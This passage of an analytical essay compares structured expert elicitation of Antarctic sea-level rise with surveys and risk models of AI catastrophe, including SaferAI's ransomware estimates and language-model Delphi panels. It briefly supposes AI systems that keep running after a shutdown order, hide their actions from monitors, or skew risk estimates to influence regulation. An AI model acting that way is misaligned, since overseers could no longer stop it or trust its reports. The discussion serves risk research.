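The most important cause is that people don't adjust their estimates enough when they imagine the earlier steps coming true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, Carlsmith's third and fifth steps each have a 70% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 40% chance, and multiplying the two chances gives 16%. But the chance that both happen is the average of 49% and 1%, which is 25%. Once the third step has happened,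 AI is probably hard to control, so the fifth step's chance rises from 40% to 62.5%.

Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving frozen bodies. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman points out that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that businesses use the same method fairly successfully to predict how many potential customers will buy something. He concedes that it is hard to imagine several surprising events and fully absorb what they would imply.

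The reply is mathematically correct, because the product of properly conditional probabilities equals the probability that all the steps happen, however many there are. Yudkowsky questions whether people can supply such probabilities, but a failed election forecast is weak evidence of a general bias. A chain can also have too few steps, and Carlsmith notes that estimating the conclusion directly may hide how many things have to go wrong.

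As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep the versions consistent. A better test would be to randomly assign people to estimate three steps, six steps or the overall probability.

Carlsmith also accepts that the chain gives a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because some could happen without every step in it, and suggests adding a percentage point or two. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who lists many routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates each can make almost anything look likely. Simply adding the probabilities also double-counts futures in which two routes occur together.

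### Leaving the links in the respondent's head

ESPAI's extinction questions ask for the total probability directly, which avoids these calculations. AI Impacts doesn't need a complete list of routes or a copula, and nobody can lower the answer by adding steps. Respondents can also allow for links that would be hard to model, such as the possibility that a race between companies makes AI systems both less safe and harder to withdraw.

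The drawback is that nobody can check whether respondents allowed for such links. If the organisers of the ice-sheet study had asked only for the total in 2300, one glaciologist might have added up the three 95th percentiles and another might have treated the ice sheets as independent. Their answers could have differed by almost 4 metres even if they agreed about each ice sheet, and the analysts would have thought they disagreed about the ice sheets themselves.

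A single number also doesn't show how much a respondent's estimate should change with new evidence. Suppose one researcher thinks advanced AI has a 90% chance of being built and a 5.6% chance of causing extinction if it is. Another puts these chances at 10% and 50%. Both would answer about 5% in the survey. If advanced AI is then built, the first should raise their estimate only to about 5.6%, while the second should raise theirs to 50%.

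AI Impacts could ask some respondents for both the total probability of an outcome and the conditional probabilities of a few steps leading to it. If a researcher's steps multiply to 1% but their total is 10%, they may have another route to the outcome in mind or may have overlooked a link between the steps, and AI Impacts could ask a follow-up question to find out which.

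## How the estimates were used and what later evidence showed

Bamber and colleagues published their ice-sheet estimates in 2019, two years before the IPCC's next full report on the physical science of climate. The estimates had a long upper tail that rested on the weighted judgments of eight experts. The IPCC reported the estimates but left them out of its main projections.

### The IPCC's low-confidence column

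The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding by the quality and agreement of the evidence, separately from how probable an outcome is. Its main sea-level projections include only processes in which it has at least medium confidence. It also gave two low-confidence alternatives, one from an Antarctic model that includes ice-cliff collapse and one from the 2019 elicitation. The table shows the median projections for 2100 under very high emissions, in centimetres above the 1995–2014 average, with the 17th and 83rd percentiles in brackets.

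| Method | Greenland | Antarctica | Total from all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-confidence processes | 13 (9–18) | 12 (3–34) | 77 (63–101) |
| With ice-cliff model | 13 (9–18) | 34 (19–53) | 99 (82–119) |
| With 2019 elicitation | 23 (10–59) | 21 (2–56) | 100 (70–160) |

The ice-cliff model and the elicitation have almost the same median total, but for different reasons. The model changes only the Antarctic contribution, whereas the experts expected more ice loss from both Antarctica and Greenland and were far less sure about Greenland than the IPCC. The ice-cliff range is narrow because it comes from a single model and doesn't include uncertainty about whether that model is right. The choice of method matters much less under low emissions, where the three median totals are 44, 41 and 53 cm.

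The IPCC gave two reasons for its low confidence in the elicitation. Individual experts may have allowed for processes that nobody can yet quantify well, and nobody had examined the experts' reasoning in detail. The first is a strange objection, since analysts turn to experts largely because models leave such processes out. The second is more serious. Bamber and colleagues asked the experts for written explanations, but a reader can't tell from them, for instance, how much of the pooled 95th percentile depends on ice cliffs.

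The IPCC combined the methods without weighting them, taking the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile that any of them produced. For 2100 this gives a range of 63 to 160 cm. The same procedure with the 5th and 95th percentiles gives 50 to 230 cm. The first range has at least a 66% chance of containing the outcome if any one of the methods is right, whichever it is.

Using an envelope avoids the arguments about weights and averages that followed the first elicitation, but it means each limit comes from the most extreme method. The 160 cm limit comes from the elicitation alone. For 2150, the ice-cliff model raises the upper limit from the elicitation's 294 cm to 482 cm.

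The IPCC said that it could not robustly quantify the likelihood of such high outcomes, and instead described them in a storyline, an account of how events could plausibly unfold. In this storyline, strong warming breaks up Antarctica's ice shelves earlier than models project, both kinds of marine instability become widespread, and Greenland loses more ice through melting and faster flow. The IPCC expects these processes to be strongly correlated because the same warming drives them all. It also argues that sea level will rise more than 101 cm over centuries or millennia under any warming scenario, so the main uncertainty is when.

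Scientists can use the storyline to decide where to look for early warnings, above all at Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, which would retreat to deeper ground in about 30 years at its present rate. Planners can use the projections to estimate when sea-level rise will pass 1 metre. That is likely to happen between about 2100 and 2150 if only medium-confidence processes are counted, but it could happen by about 2080 if low-confidence processes are included.

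Some of this reached the public. A chart in the IPCC's later summary of its reports, *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900*, shows the low-confidence 83rd percentile as a separate dashed curve. The Hong Kong Observatory plots the low-confidence range as a grey bar beside the coloured ones. But both stop at the 83rd percentile, so neither shows the one-in-twenty outcome, which coastal planners most needed from the experts.

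### A plain survey of 106 sea-level experts

The same IPCC report's supplementary tables list the results of the formal elicitation next to those of an ordinary survey. In the survey, published by Benjamin Horton and colleagues in 2020, 106 experts estimated sea-level rise from all causes. The tables don't give the survey's response rate, so they don't show how selective the sample was. All figures here are in centimetres and assume high emissions.

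| Year and range | 2020 survey | 2019 elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2100, 17th–83rd percentile | 61–130 | 77–172 |
| 2100, 5th–95th percentile | 43–163 | 60–236 |
| 2300, 17th–83rd percentile | 167–561 | 260–650 |
| 2300, 5th–95th percentile | 88–783 | 180–1,180 |

(The elicitation's 77–172 cm differs from the 70–160 cm in the earlier table because the IPCC combined the experts' ice-sheet figures with its own estimates for seawater and glaciers.)

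The two methods differ most in the upper tail. For 2100, the elicitation's 95th percentile is 73 cm higher than the survey's, while its 5th percentile is 17 cm higher. The elicitation's warmer scenario explains some of the gap. The rest may come from asking ice specialists, from asking about each process separately, or from a pooling rule that keeps disagreement in the tail. Performance weighting can't be the cause, because it lowered the 2018 panel's mean estimate.

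The survey's respondents may also have stayed closer to published models. Their 95th percentile of 163 cm is almost the same as the IPCC's upper limit of 1.6 metres for published projections that exclude ice-cliff collapse and expert elicitation. If they did stay closer to those models, the survey mostly measured what experts had read, and adding more respondents would not have produced a longer tail.

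The IPCC treated the survey as context and did not use it in any projection. The formal procedure therefore affected how the IPCC used experts' answers, although the formally elicited answers still received only low confidence. Nobody yet knows which tail estimate is more accurate. The plain survey gave the lower figures, so this comparison does not support the assumption that a survey without a protocol must exaggerate extreme risks.

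Other researchers have tried to merge expert judgment with models. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen and colleagues, 2022) lists several projections that mix methods, including one from 2015 by Aslak Grinsted and colleagues. Its 90% range for 2100 under high emissions is 43 to 181 cm, with an upper limit between those of the survey and the 2019 elicitation. A merged figure is convenient for planners, but it hides the disagreement visible in the IPCC's separate columns.

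### Antarctica's next thirty years

The strongest test so far of the IPCC's high-impact path is a synthesis of ice-sheet model projections that Felicity McCormack of Monash University and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2026. *Antarctica offers 30 years of predictability in sea-level rise* (Jones, 2026), written for McCormack's research programme, reports that today's rate of Antarctic ice loss strongly predicts the rate over the next 30 to 50 years. The team says this rules out the high-impact path up to mid-century. *Antarctic Ice Sheet Monitoring Informs Better Near-Term Sea-Level Rise Adaptation Plans* (Klein, Imdieke and Pearson, 2026) adds that the relationship holds until about 2055 whether emissions are high or low.

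The explanation is inertia. Each drainage basin has a "reservoir time", a measure of how long the ice near its edge takes to respond fully to a change. It is shorter where the ice at the edge is thinner and more snow falls. *Reservoir time* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives 11 years for the Antarctic Peninsula, 53 years for the Amundsen Sea sector (which contains Thwaites), and up to 485 years for some central basins. If an ice shelf collapsed today, the glaciers behind it would speed up somewhat at once, but sustained acceleration would take decades.

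On the path that the team rejects, the sea rises by 7 mm a year in 2025 and 13 mm a year in 2055, or about 30 cm between those years. These figures must cover all causes of sea level rise. Monash University's *Antarctica is giving us a warning of sea level rise* attributes the near-doubling to Antarctica alone, which can't be right because the whole ocean rose by an average of only 3.25 mm a year between 1993 and 2018.

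The rejected path is close to what the 2018 experts expected for mid-century. Extrapolating the satellite record puts sea level about 8 cm above its 1995–2014 level by 2025, and the path would add about 24 cm by 2050, for a total of about 32 cm. That is well within the elicitation's 17th to 83rd percentile range for 2050, which the IPCC lists as 25 to 45 cm. If McCormack's team is right, the experts were probably too pessimistic about 2050, although Greenland could still bring the total that high. The medium-confidence range, 20 to 30 cm, would then be the better forecast. Measurements up to 2050 will show which forecast was better and provide the first real test of the elicitation.

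Caution is warranted because a synthesis of model runs can test only the processes that the models contain, and the IPCC's high-impact path was meant to allow for processes that they leave out. McCormack also adds the condition that the models must reproduce the ice loss observed today. In *On the predictability of Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise*, Mosbeux, Durand and colleagues (2026) compared six state-of-the-art models with observations since the early 1990s and found limited agreement across most of the ice sheet. The present rate of loss predicted the future contribution only in the Amundsen Sea sector, where it did so to 2100 and beyond.

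McCormack's team finds that predictability fades with time for Antarctica as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with Mosbeux and colleagues' finding that it lasts in one region. The Amundsen Sea sector is losing ice fastest, so it may account for much of the relationship in the continental total. Even there, the way modellers fit a model to observations affects the forecast. A researcher who studied Thwaites says the choice of calibration method "changes the future you get" (sciencenews.dk, *One Antarctic glacier could soon lose mass at the same rate*).

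Neither study tests the experts' tail estimates for 2100. In McCormack's results, predictability drops below a useful level around 2080, which the team calls a practical threshold and not a physical boundary, and little remains by 2100. By then, retreat over deepening ground and seawater pushing in beneath the ice have had time to take effect.

### Ice cliffs and other new evidence

The case for runaway ice-cliff collapse has weakened since 2021. *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable* (2024) notes that all earlier projections with the mechanism came from one model and a simple formula. Its researchers put a more physically based version into three models and removed the floating ice in front of Thwaites. The glacier did not retreat further this century in any of them. When the researchers forced it back to expose a taller cliff, the ice thinned and sped up, which slowed iceberg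 calving and stabilised the cliff. SciTechDaily's *Something Unexpected Is Happening to Antarctica’s Collapsing Ice Cliffs* (2026) reports that satellite observations also show real cliffs stabilising after collapsing unexpectedly fast.

This evidence bears most directly on the IPCC's 482 cm for 2150, which comes from the ice-cliff model. Its effect on the elicited 160 cm for 2100 is harder to judge. The experts met in 2018, two years after the first alarming ice-cliff projection, and some probably allowed for it in their estimates. Because the experts didn't give separate estimates with and without ice cliffs, analysts can't subtract that part without asking them again.

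Some recent estimates for 2100 are well below the upper tail of the experts' estimates. *Committed Antarctic Ice Sheet mass loss* (Lin, 2026) describes a study that trained AI on ice-sheet simulations and kept only the projections consistent with satellite data since 2002. Under very high emissions, Antarctica could add as much as 25 cm to sea level by 2100, less than half the elicitation's 83rd percentile of 56 cm. But Lin acknowledges that the simulations omit how ice cracks and how water moves beneath it, and that any such process could change the estimate.

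Other results have raised projections. A new model from NASA and UC Irvine (2026) projects that Thwaites will add up to 3 cm to sea level by 2100 without any further warming, twice the previous estimates, because warm seawater reaches more of the glacier's underside. That is still small compared with the experts' upper estimates. The range for 2300 remains enormous. ICCI's *Today’s Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* summarises a December 2025 study in which very high emissions lead to as much as 6 metres of sea-level rise from Antarctica. The new evidence suggests that the experts' upper estimates for this century were too high, but most of it comes from the kind of model whose gaps were the reason for asking experts.

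### The 5% without a label

AI survey results have no equivalent of the IPCC's separate column. People usually quote ESPAI's 5% without the spread of answers, the wording of the question or any statement of confidence. There is also no agreed scale for judging such numbers. For example, Lina Khan called her own estimate of 15% techno-optimistic when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention Khan's remark in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the fullest case against using these figures. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a probability alone is not an explanation. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or showing a record of good judgment.

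Narayanan and Kapoor think all three methods fail for extinction caused by AI. They argue that no past event is similar enough, and that there is no theory like the one that lets scientists estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. The remaining method is judgment, and forecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that it looks like zero on the chart.

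They say a track record can't show who is right, because exaggerating tiny risks barely changes a forecaster's score. In their example, one forecaster always gives an event's true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that showing the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

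This overstates the difficulty because it assumes the two forecasters judge different events, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both judge the same events, a rough calculation for the first rule gives about 100,000 forecasts. The number falls to about 1,000 if every event has a true chance below 1%, which is still far too many for a workshop.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to make the estimates too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who believe that can easily imagine it going badly. A higher response rate would not remove this bias, because the bias comes from who enters the field. They give another reason that applies to scored forecasters but not to ESPAI's respondents. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure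 forecaster has a motive to round up.

They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that only combine researchers' answers, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they accept forecasts of AI milestones, because these can be checked often enough to show who forecasts well.

AI Impacts, however, defends the survey by arguing that policy rests on guesses anyway, and that many informed people often guess better than a few officials. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology, for example, is guessing the size of the benefits and harms, whether or not anyone writes the numbers down. AI Impacts recommends treating the results as rough estimates and responding with urgent, more careful analysis rather than acting on the exact figures.

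The reply is right that a policy that ignores the numbers still relies on guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgment about the same unprecedented event. They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, a political choice that no forecast can settle. One reader of their essay asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

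But the reply doesn't show that the 5% is accurate. A large group of informed people guesses better than a few officials only if its members know something relevant and make different errors. The superforecasters and experts in the tournament had months to share what they knew, and their estimates still did not converge. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) takes the middle position that expert opinion may be the best evidence available, but policymakers can ask experts for something other than a probability. The IPCC's storyline is an example of what they could ask for.

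### Which objections also apply to the ice

Several of these objections also apply to the ice-sheet estimates. Nobody has measured the collapse of a large ice sheet as it happened. The rapid sea-level rise 14,500 years ago is a partial precedent, but the IPCC still cannot say with confidence how much of it came from Antarctica. The objection about track records applies too, because the seed questions hardly tested the experts' estimates of extreme outcomes.

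The lack of a theory is a weaker objection to the ice estimates than to the AI estimates. Physics limits how much ice there is and how fast it can flow, and McCormack's reservoir times show that a simple physical argument can narrow a tail that experts had left wide. No comparable argument yet limits how quickly an AI system could gain power. The glaciologists also disagreed much less. The two most heavily weighted expected average rises that differed by less than a factor of two, whereas estimates of AI risk differ by factors of a hundred or more.

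The demand for an explanation applies almost fully to the experts' estimates, and the IPCC itself objected that nobody had examined their reasoning in detail. It labelled the numbers and kept them separate. If it had ignored them, as Narayanan and Kapoor's rule for surveys would require, its upper limit for sea-level rise by 2100 would have been 119 cm instead of 160 cm, and it would have had no high estimate for Greenland. A doubtful number with a warning is more useful than no number to someone choosing a coastal site for a nuclear power station.

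Mistakes would have different consequences in the two fields. A city that prepares for 160 cm of sea-level rise and gets 80 cm has wasted money, but it can limit the waste by building in stages and stopping early. Restrictions on AI would affect people and companies that may not accept the estimate, and the benefits they gave up might be hard to recover. Waiting may also be more dangerous with AI, because a loss of control might come with very little warning, while sea-level rise comes with decades of it.

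Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay identified a difference that better forecasting would not remove. Climate scientists can separate the danger from the response to it by asking what happens if nobody cuts emissions. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. The glaciologists took the warming as given, whereas an ESPAI respondent who answers 5% has had to guess how hard companies and governments will try to prevent the disaster. A government therefore can't learn from that figure how much its efforts would change the risk.

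## Structured elicitation applied to AI risk

Since 2025, a few researchers have asked experts about AI risk in a way that could help a government compare policies. They take a specific harm, split it into measurable parts and ask a small panel of specialists about each part under a formal protocol. Most of this work concerns cyberattacks, and much of it comes from researchers at one organisation, SaferAI.

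### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI's researchers used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. For the share of firms that will suffer a certain kind of fraud next year, an expert might answer 2%, 10% and 4%, with 80% confidence.

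The experts then discuss why their answers differ. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, the group discussed everyone's ranges and a provisional pooled range. Each expert then privately gives a second set of numbers, which may be the same as the first. The analysts combine only the second set.

The glaciologists had to give values for fixed probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%. Under IDEA, experts choose their own lower and upper limits and then state how confident they are that the true value lies between them. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the procedure in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. But one expert may give a 70% range and another a 95% range, so analysts have to fit a distribution to each before pooling them.

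IDEA grew out of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, a facilitator collects the experts' estimates and reasons, circulates an anonymous summary, and repeats this until the answers converge, without the experts debating one another directly. Lorenz and Fritz note in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) that three rounds typically take three to four months. IDEA has two rounds, with a conversation among the experts in between, and doesn't aim for agreement on the numbers. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains that the experts need only agree on what the terms mean, because pressure to reach a consensus can distort their judgments. If experts converge out of politeness, the group looks more certain even though its members have learned nothing.

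The Classical Model differs from both mainly in its scoring. Like IDEA, the ice-sheet workshops included discussion, private answers and a chance to revise, but their organisers also used seed questions to decide whose answers counted. Analysts could add seed questions to an IDEA study too.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out SaferAI's approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They calculate the expected yearly damage from one type of attack as

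R = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of groups that attempt it, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the damage from each success. If 100 groups make 10 attempts each, 5% succeed and each success costs $200,000, the expected damage is $10 million a year. Small changes add up quickly in such a product. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the damage would be about five times as high.

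The researchers first use incident reports and other records to estimate the factors for a world without useful AI, then have a specialist check the estimates. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer did check the estimates, although the researchers tested only one person.

Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems of a given ability. The researchers define that ability with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI. They name one task and ask the expert to suppose that it is the hardest the system can solve more than nine times out of ten. Like the temperature path in the ice-sheet study, the task gives all the experts a shared assumption, which ESPAI's respondents lacked. The experts don't have to guess when AI will reach that level.

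Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They could ask human experts about only one, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part.

That one model had ten risk factors, each with five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so each expert had to give 200 numbers, along with written reasons, in each of two rounds. Unlike the glaciologists, the cybersecurity experts worked in their own time over a longer period. According to the methodology paper, a single model takes up to a month of part-time work. Between the rounds, the experts met online for a discussion run by superforecasters.

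To pool the answers, a computer repeatedly picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the total damage. This produces an equal-weight linear pool of the experts' totals, which keeps their disagreement in the tail. Drawing every value from the same expert also preserves some of the links between the factors, since a person who expects AI to help attackers at one step probably expects it to help at others.

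Murray and colleagues also did not model other dependencies between variables. For example, more criminals would presumably attempt an attack that succeeded more often. They considered using copulas to represent dependencies but left them out for simplicity. The glaciologists, by contrast, answered direct questions about joint extremes.

### What the nine experts disagreed about

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit. But the disagreement about counts and damage also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, which suggests that the experts were less sure what very capable systems would change.

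Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. An expert who knows that colleagues disagree might reasonably be less certain. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.38 for the typical expert, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This check is a poor substitute for seed questions, because the expert furthest from the group may be right.

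A few answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate was a third of the no-AI baseline, which suggests that the expert either thought AI would hinder attackers or hadn't read the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. The nine experts are weighted equally, so each supplies 11% of the pooled distribution, and one careless answer can change it considerably.

The pooled estimate of total damage was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. The expected damage therefore depends heavily on the highest estimates, just as one answer of 50% can dominate the mean of a small group's extinction estimates. A seed test would be valuable for the experts who gave the highest estimates.

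For the other eight types of attack, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. A system able to solve every benchmark task raised it further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the attacks.

In the other two models, expected damage fell when attackers used the AI of the time. The language model's explanation was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that some of the apparent fall was a side effect of the ranges the language model gave. These were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which cut off the long upper tail and so lowered the mean.

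Both the human experts and the language model gave estimates for the ransomware model, so the two can be compared directly. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the language model's counts and damage figures were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the experts' figure for the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. If the same bias affects the other eight risk models, their results are too low.

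Murray and colleagues offer their figures for comparing risks and finding disagreements, and advise against basing decisions on the exact values. They did not model how defenders would respond. They also asked experts about uncertainty in the average yearly damage, so their results give little information about the worst years. An expert might be sure that damage averages $10 million a year and still expect one year in 50 to cost $300 million. The study's 95th percentile is therefore a high estimate of the average, not the damage in a one-in-twenty bad year. Estimating the tail would require separate questions, which the researchers recommend asking.

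Evidence could contradict these estimates within a few years, which is a great advantage over an extinction probability. According to the methodology paper, one model predicts that ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security firms to notice, once AI can solve all the tasks in one benchmark. A failed prediction would be a reason to revise the estimates, though it would not prove them wrong, because defences and AI systems both keep changing.

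### Language models in place of experts

Recruiting nine people for a month to fill in one risk model is slow, and a full picture of AI risk would need many such models. Lorenz and Fritz propose running the whole Delphi process with language models. Each imaginary panellist has a different professional background, and another language model acts as the facilitator.

Nobody knows the true values of most quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on published results for various AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and had five panellists estimate it from the rest. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two of the five language models in the main test.

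| Benchmark | AI agents | Correlation with true success rates | Average error | Average error from a simple mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10 | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

The panels were much better than a simple average. But estimating an AI agent's test score when you can see the scores of similar agents is far easier than estimating how much damage criminals will do with it. The panels also relied heavily on the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of both agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. The correlation on BountyBench was high partly because the panels could tell easy types of task from hard ones, and within a single type it was 0.71.

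The accuracy test also used only one round of answers, so it shows that language models can make good estimates of this kind, but not that a simulated Delphi discussion improves them.

The panellists' plausible ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses, which is the most important weakness for tail risks. The true value fell inside a panellist's range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz call their estimates well calibrated, by which they mean that predicted success rates matched observed rates on average. A panel can achieve that even if its ranges are far too narrow. Lorenz and Fritz also warn readers not to treat the ranges as confidence intervals.

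Lorenz and Fritz then compared the language models with human panels. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of experts had estimated how likely criminals were to succeed at one task with AI's help. GPT-5.1's answers differed from the first group's by 5 percentage points on average, but the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6, so the model's agreement with one group is weak evidence that its answers are accurate.

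The comparison did show that it is useful to be able to repeat an elicitation quickly. The ransomware questionnaire gave two baseline figures, a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 when one does. Panellists were meant to estimate the payment, but four of the five imaginary panellists on each model began by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the error in the written reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median. The ice-sheet organisers could not correct the problem as quickly when some glaciologists misread "discharge".

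Lorenz and Fritz also reran the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation. For 2050 in the hotter scenario, both language models gave a median of about 65 mm for the ice sheets' contribution, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. The lower figure may prove more accurate, given recent evidence about Antarctica's slow response. That would not show that the language models forecast better than the experts, because their training data ran to 2024 or later and may have included the original study. When the researchers added observations published after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by a further 11% to 28%.

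A panel of imaginary experts also has less variety than its size suggests. On the ransomware questions, estimates from different panellists on the same language model differed by only 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, and by 0.5 after the simulated discussion. Estimates from the same panellist on two different language models differed by 4.8 points, and by 4.4 after discussion. Five panellists on one language model therefore make mostly the same errors. If those errors had a correlation of, for illustration, 0.9, averaging the five estimates would reduce the typical error by only 4%.

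### Too few experts and no outcomes

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed these methods. Participants thought that useful estimates require people who know both the field in which harm would occur and how AI systems work in practice, and that such people are rare. SaferAI's experience supports this, although some of the 34 specialists who did not take part may simply have been busy. Superforecasters could partly make up for the shortage, but the workshop participants doubted whether general forecasting skill extends to highly technical questions about what an AI system adds to one step of an attack.

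They were interested in using language models as a substitute but uneasy about it. One worry is circularity, since the systems producing the estimates are built in the same way as the systems being assessed. A more capable model might also skew its answers because it recognises that they will affect how people regulate AI. Using several language models from different developers would help reduce ordinary errors, but it would help less with errors that all the models learned from the same texts.

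The deeper problem is that AI risk models are hard to validate, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can check a flood model against flood records. Close agreement between language models and human experts doesn't validate a risk model, because nobody has shown that the human experts are right. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could give novices an AI system, measure how much it helps them with a task, and compare the result with what the experts predicted.

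These criticisms come partly from insiders. Four people from SaferAI co-wrote the workshop paper, and Mario Fritz, one of the two researchers behind *Scalable Delphi*, also worked on SaferAI's cyberattack study. They deserve credit for being frank about the weaknesses, but no separate group has yet repeated the human elicitation to see whether it gets similar numbers.

The evidence may also be too weak to support exact probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors place each risk in a broad band and use a procedure adapted from Delphi to reconcile their differences. A band that covers a factor of ten is easier to defend than a figure such as 4.7%, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know whether a policy would halve the risk.

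### What these studies leave to the surveys

A search of preprints from 2024 onwards found no study of AI risk that scored human experts on seed questions and weighted their answers by the results, though one may exist elsewhere. SaferAI gave its experts some simple calibration exercises for practice, then weighted their answers equally. Lorenz and Fritz used language models as panellists and tested them against known answers more thoroughly than the other elicitation studies tested their panellists, but they did not use the scores as weights either.

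The method works best for harms like ransomware, where criminals already carry out attacks, the financial losses are measurable, and specialists recognise the steps involved. Murray and colleagues believe that it could also cover loss of control over AI systems, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline in the same sense, because it could not happen without AI. Jackson and colleagues add that loss of control has no historical analogues and no agreed list of steps.

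Some of the difficulty may be what *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) calls ignorance, where people can't give even a meaningful plausible range because they don't know the relevant mechanisms or outcomes. A protocol that begins by asking for the lowest and highest plausible values assumes that experts can give such a range. For extinction, an honest expert might answer "0% and 90%", and discussion wouldn't make those limits informative.

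So estimates of the largest risks still come mostly from ESPAI's single questions, forecasting tournaments and individual efforts such as Carlsmith's, while the most careful elicitation covers smaller risks. Researchers understandably start where they have data. As a result, a government can get a detailed breakdown of the risk from ransomware but only a percentage for the risk that worries people most.

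### A scored panel on loss of control

A panel on loss of control would need questions about measurable quantities. One could be the longest time in 2030 between an order to shut down an AI system and the moment it stops running. Another could be the share of official safety tests that year in which a leading system hides what it is doing from its monitors. Experts can give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for both. The organisers would also have to specify how capable AI is assumed to be in 2030, as SaferAI did with benchmark tasks, and whether governments have introduced new rules by then. Asking each question with and without the rules would show how much the experts think policy matters.

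Suitable seed questions are easier to find than they might seem. AI companies and government testers wait weeks or months before publishing evaluation results, so an organiser could use results that no panellist has seen. Other questions could cover the human side of the problem, such as how many days companies took to withdraw a faulty product, or how many AI incidents an official report next month will list. Organisers should avoid using only questions about AI capabilities, because these would reward panellists who happened to be right about the current pace of progress.

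Variety also matters statistically, because the usual p-value assumes independent seeds. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulates panels that answer 20 related seeds. In one case, 25.5% of the well-calibrated generalists got a p-value below 0.05, when only 5% should have. A corrected score reduced this to about 9%. Without such a correction, a panel on AI could exclude many good judges because one surprise affected most of the seeds.

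Recruitment would be harder than for an elicitation on ice sheets. The organisers would want people who test AI systems, people who handle security failures, and people who know how companies and governments behave in a crisis. They would also need both sceptics and worriers, and could check for this by asking candidates beforehand for a rough estimate of the risk. Comparing two panels recruited by separate teams would show how much the result depends on who takes part.

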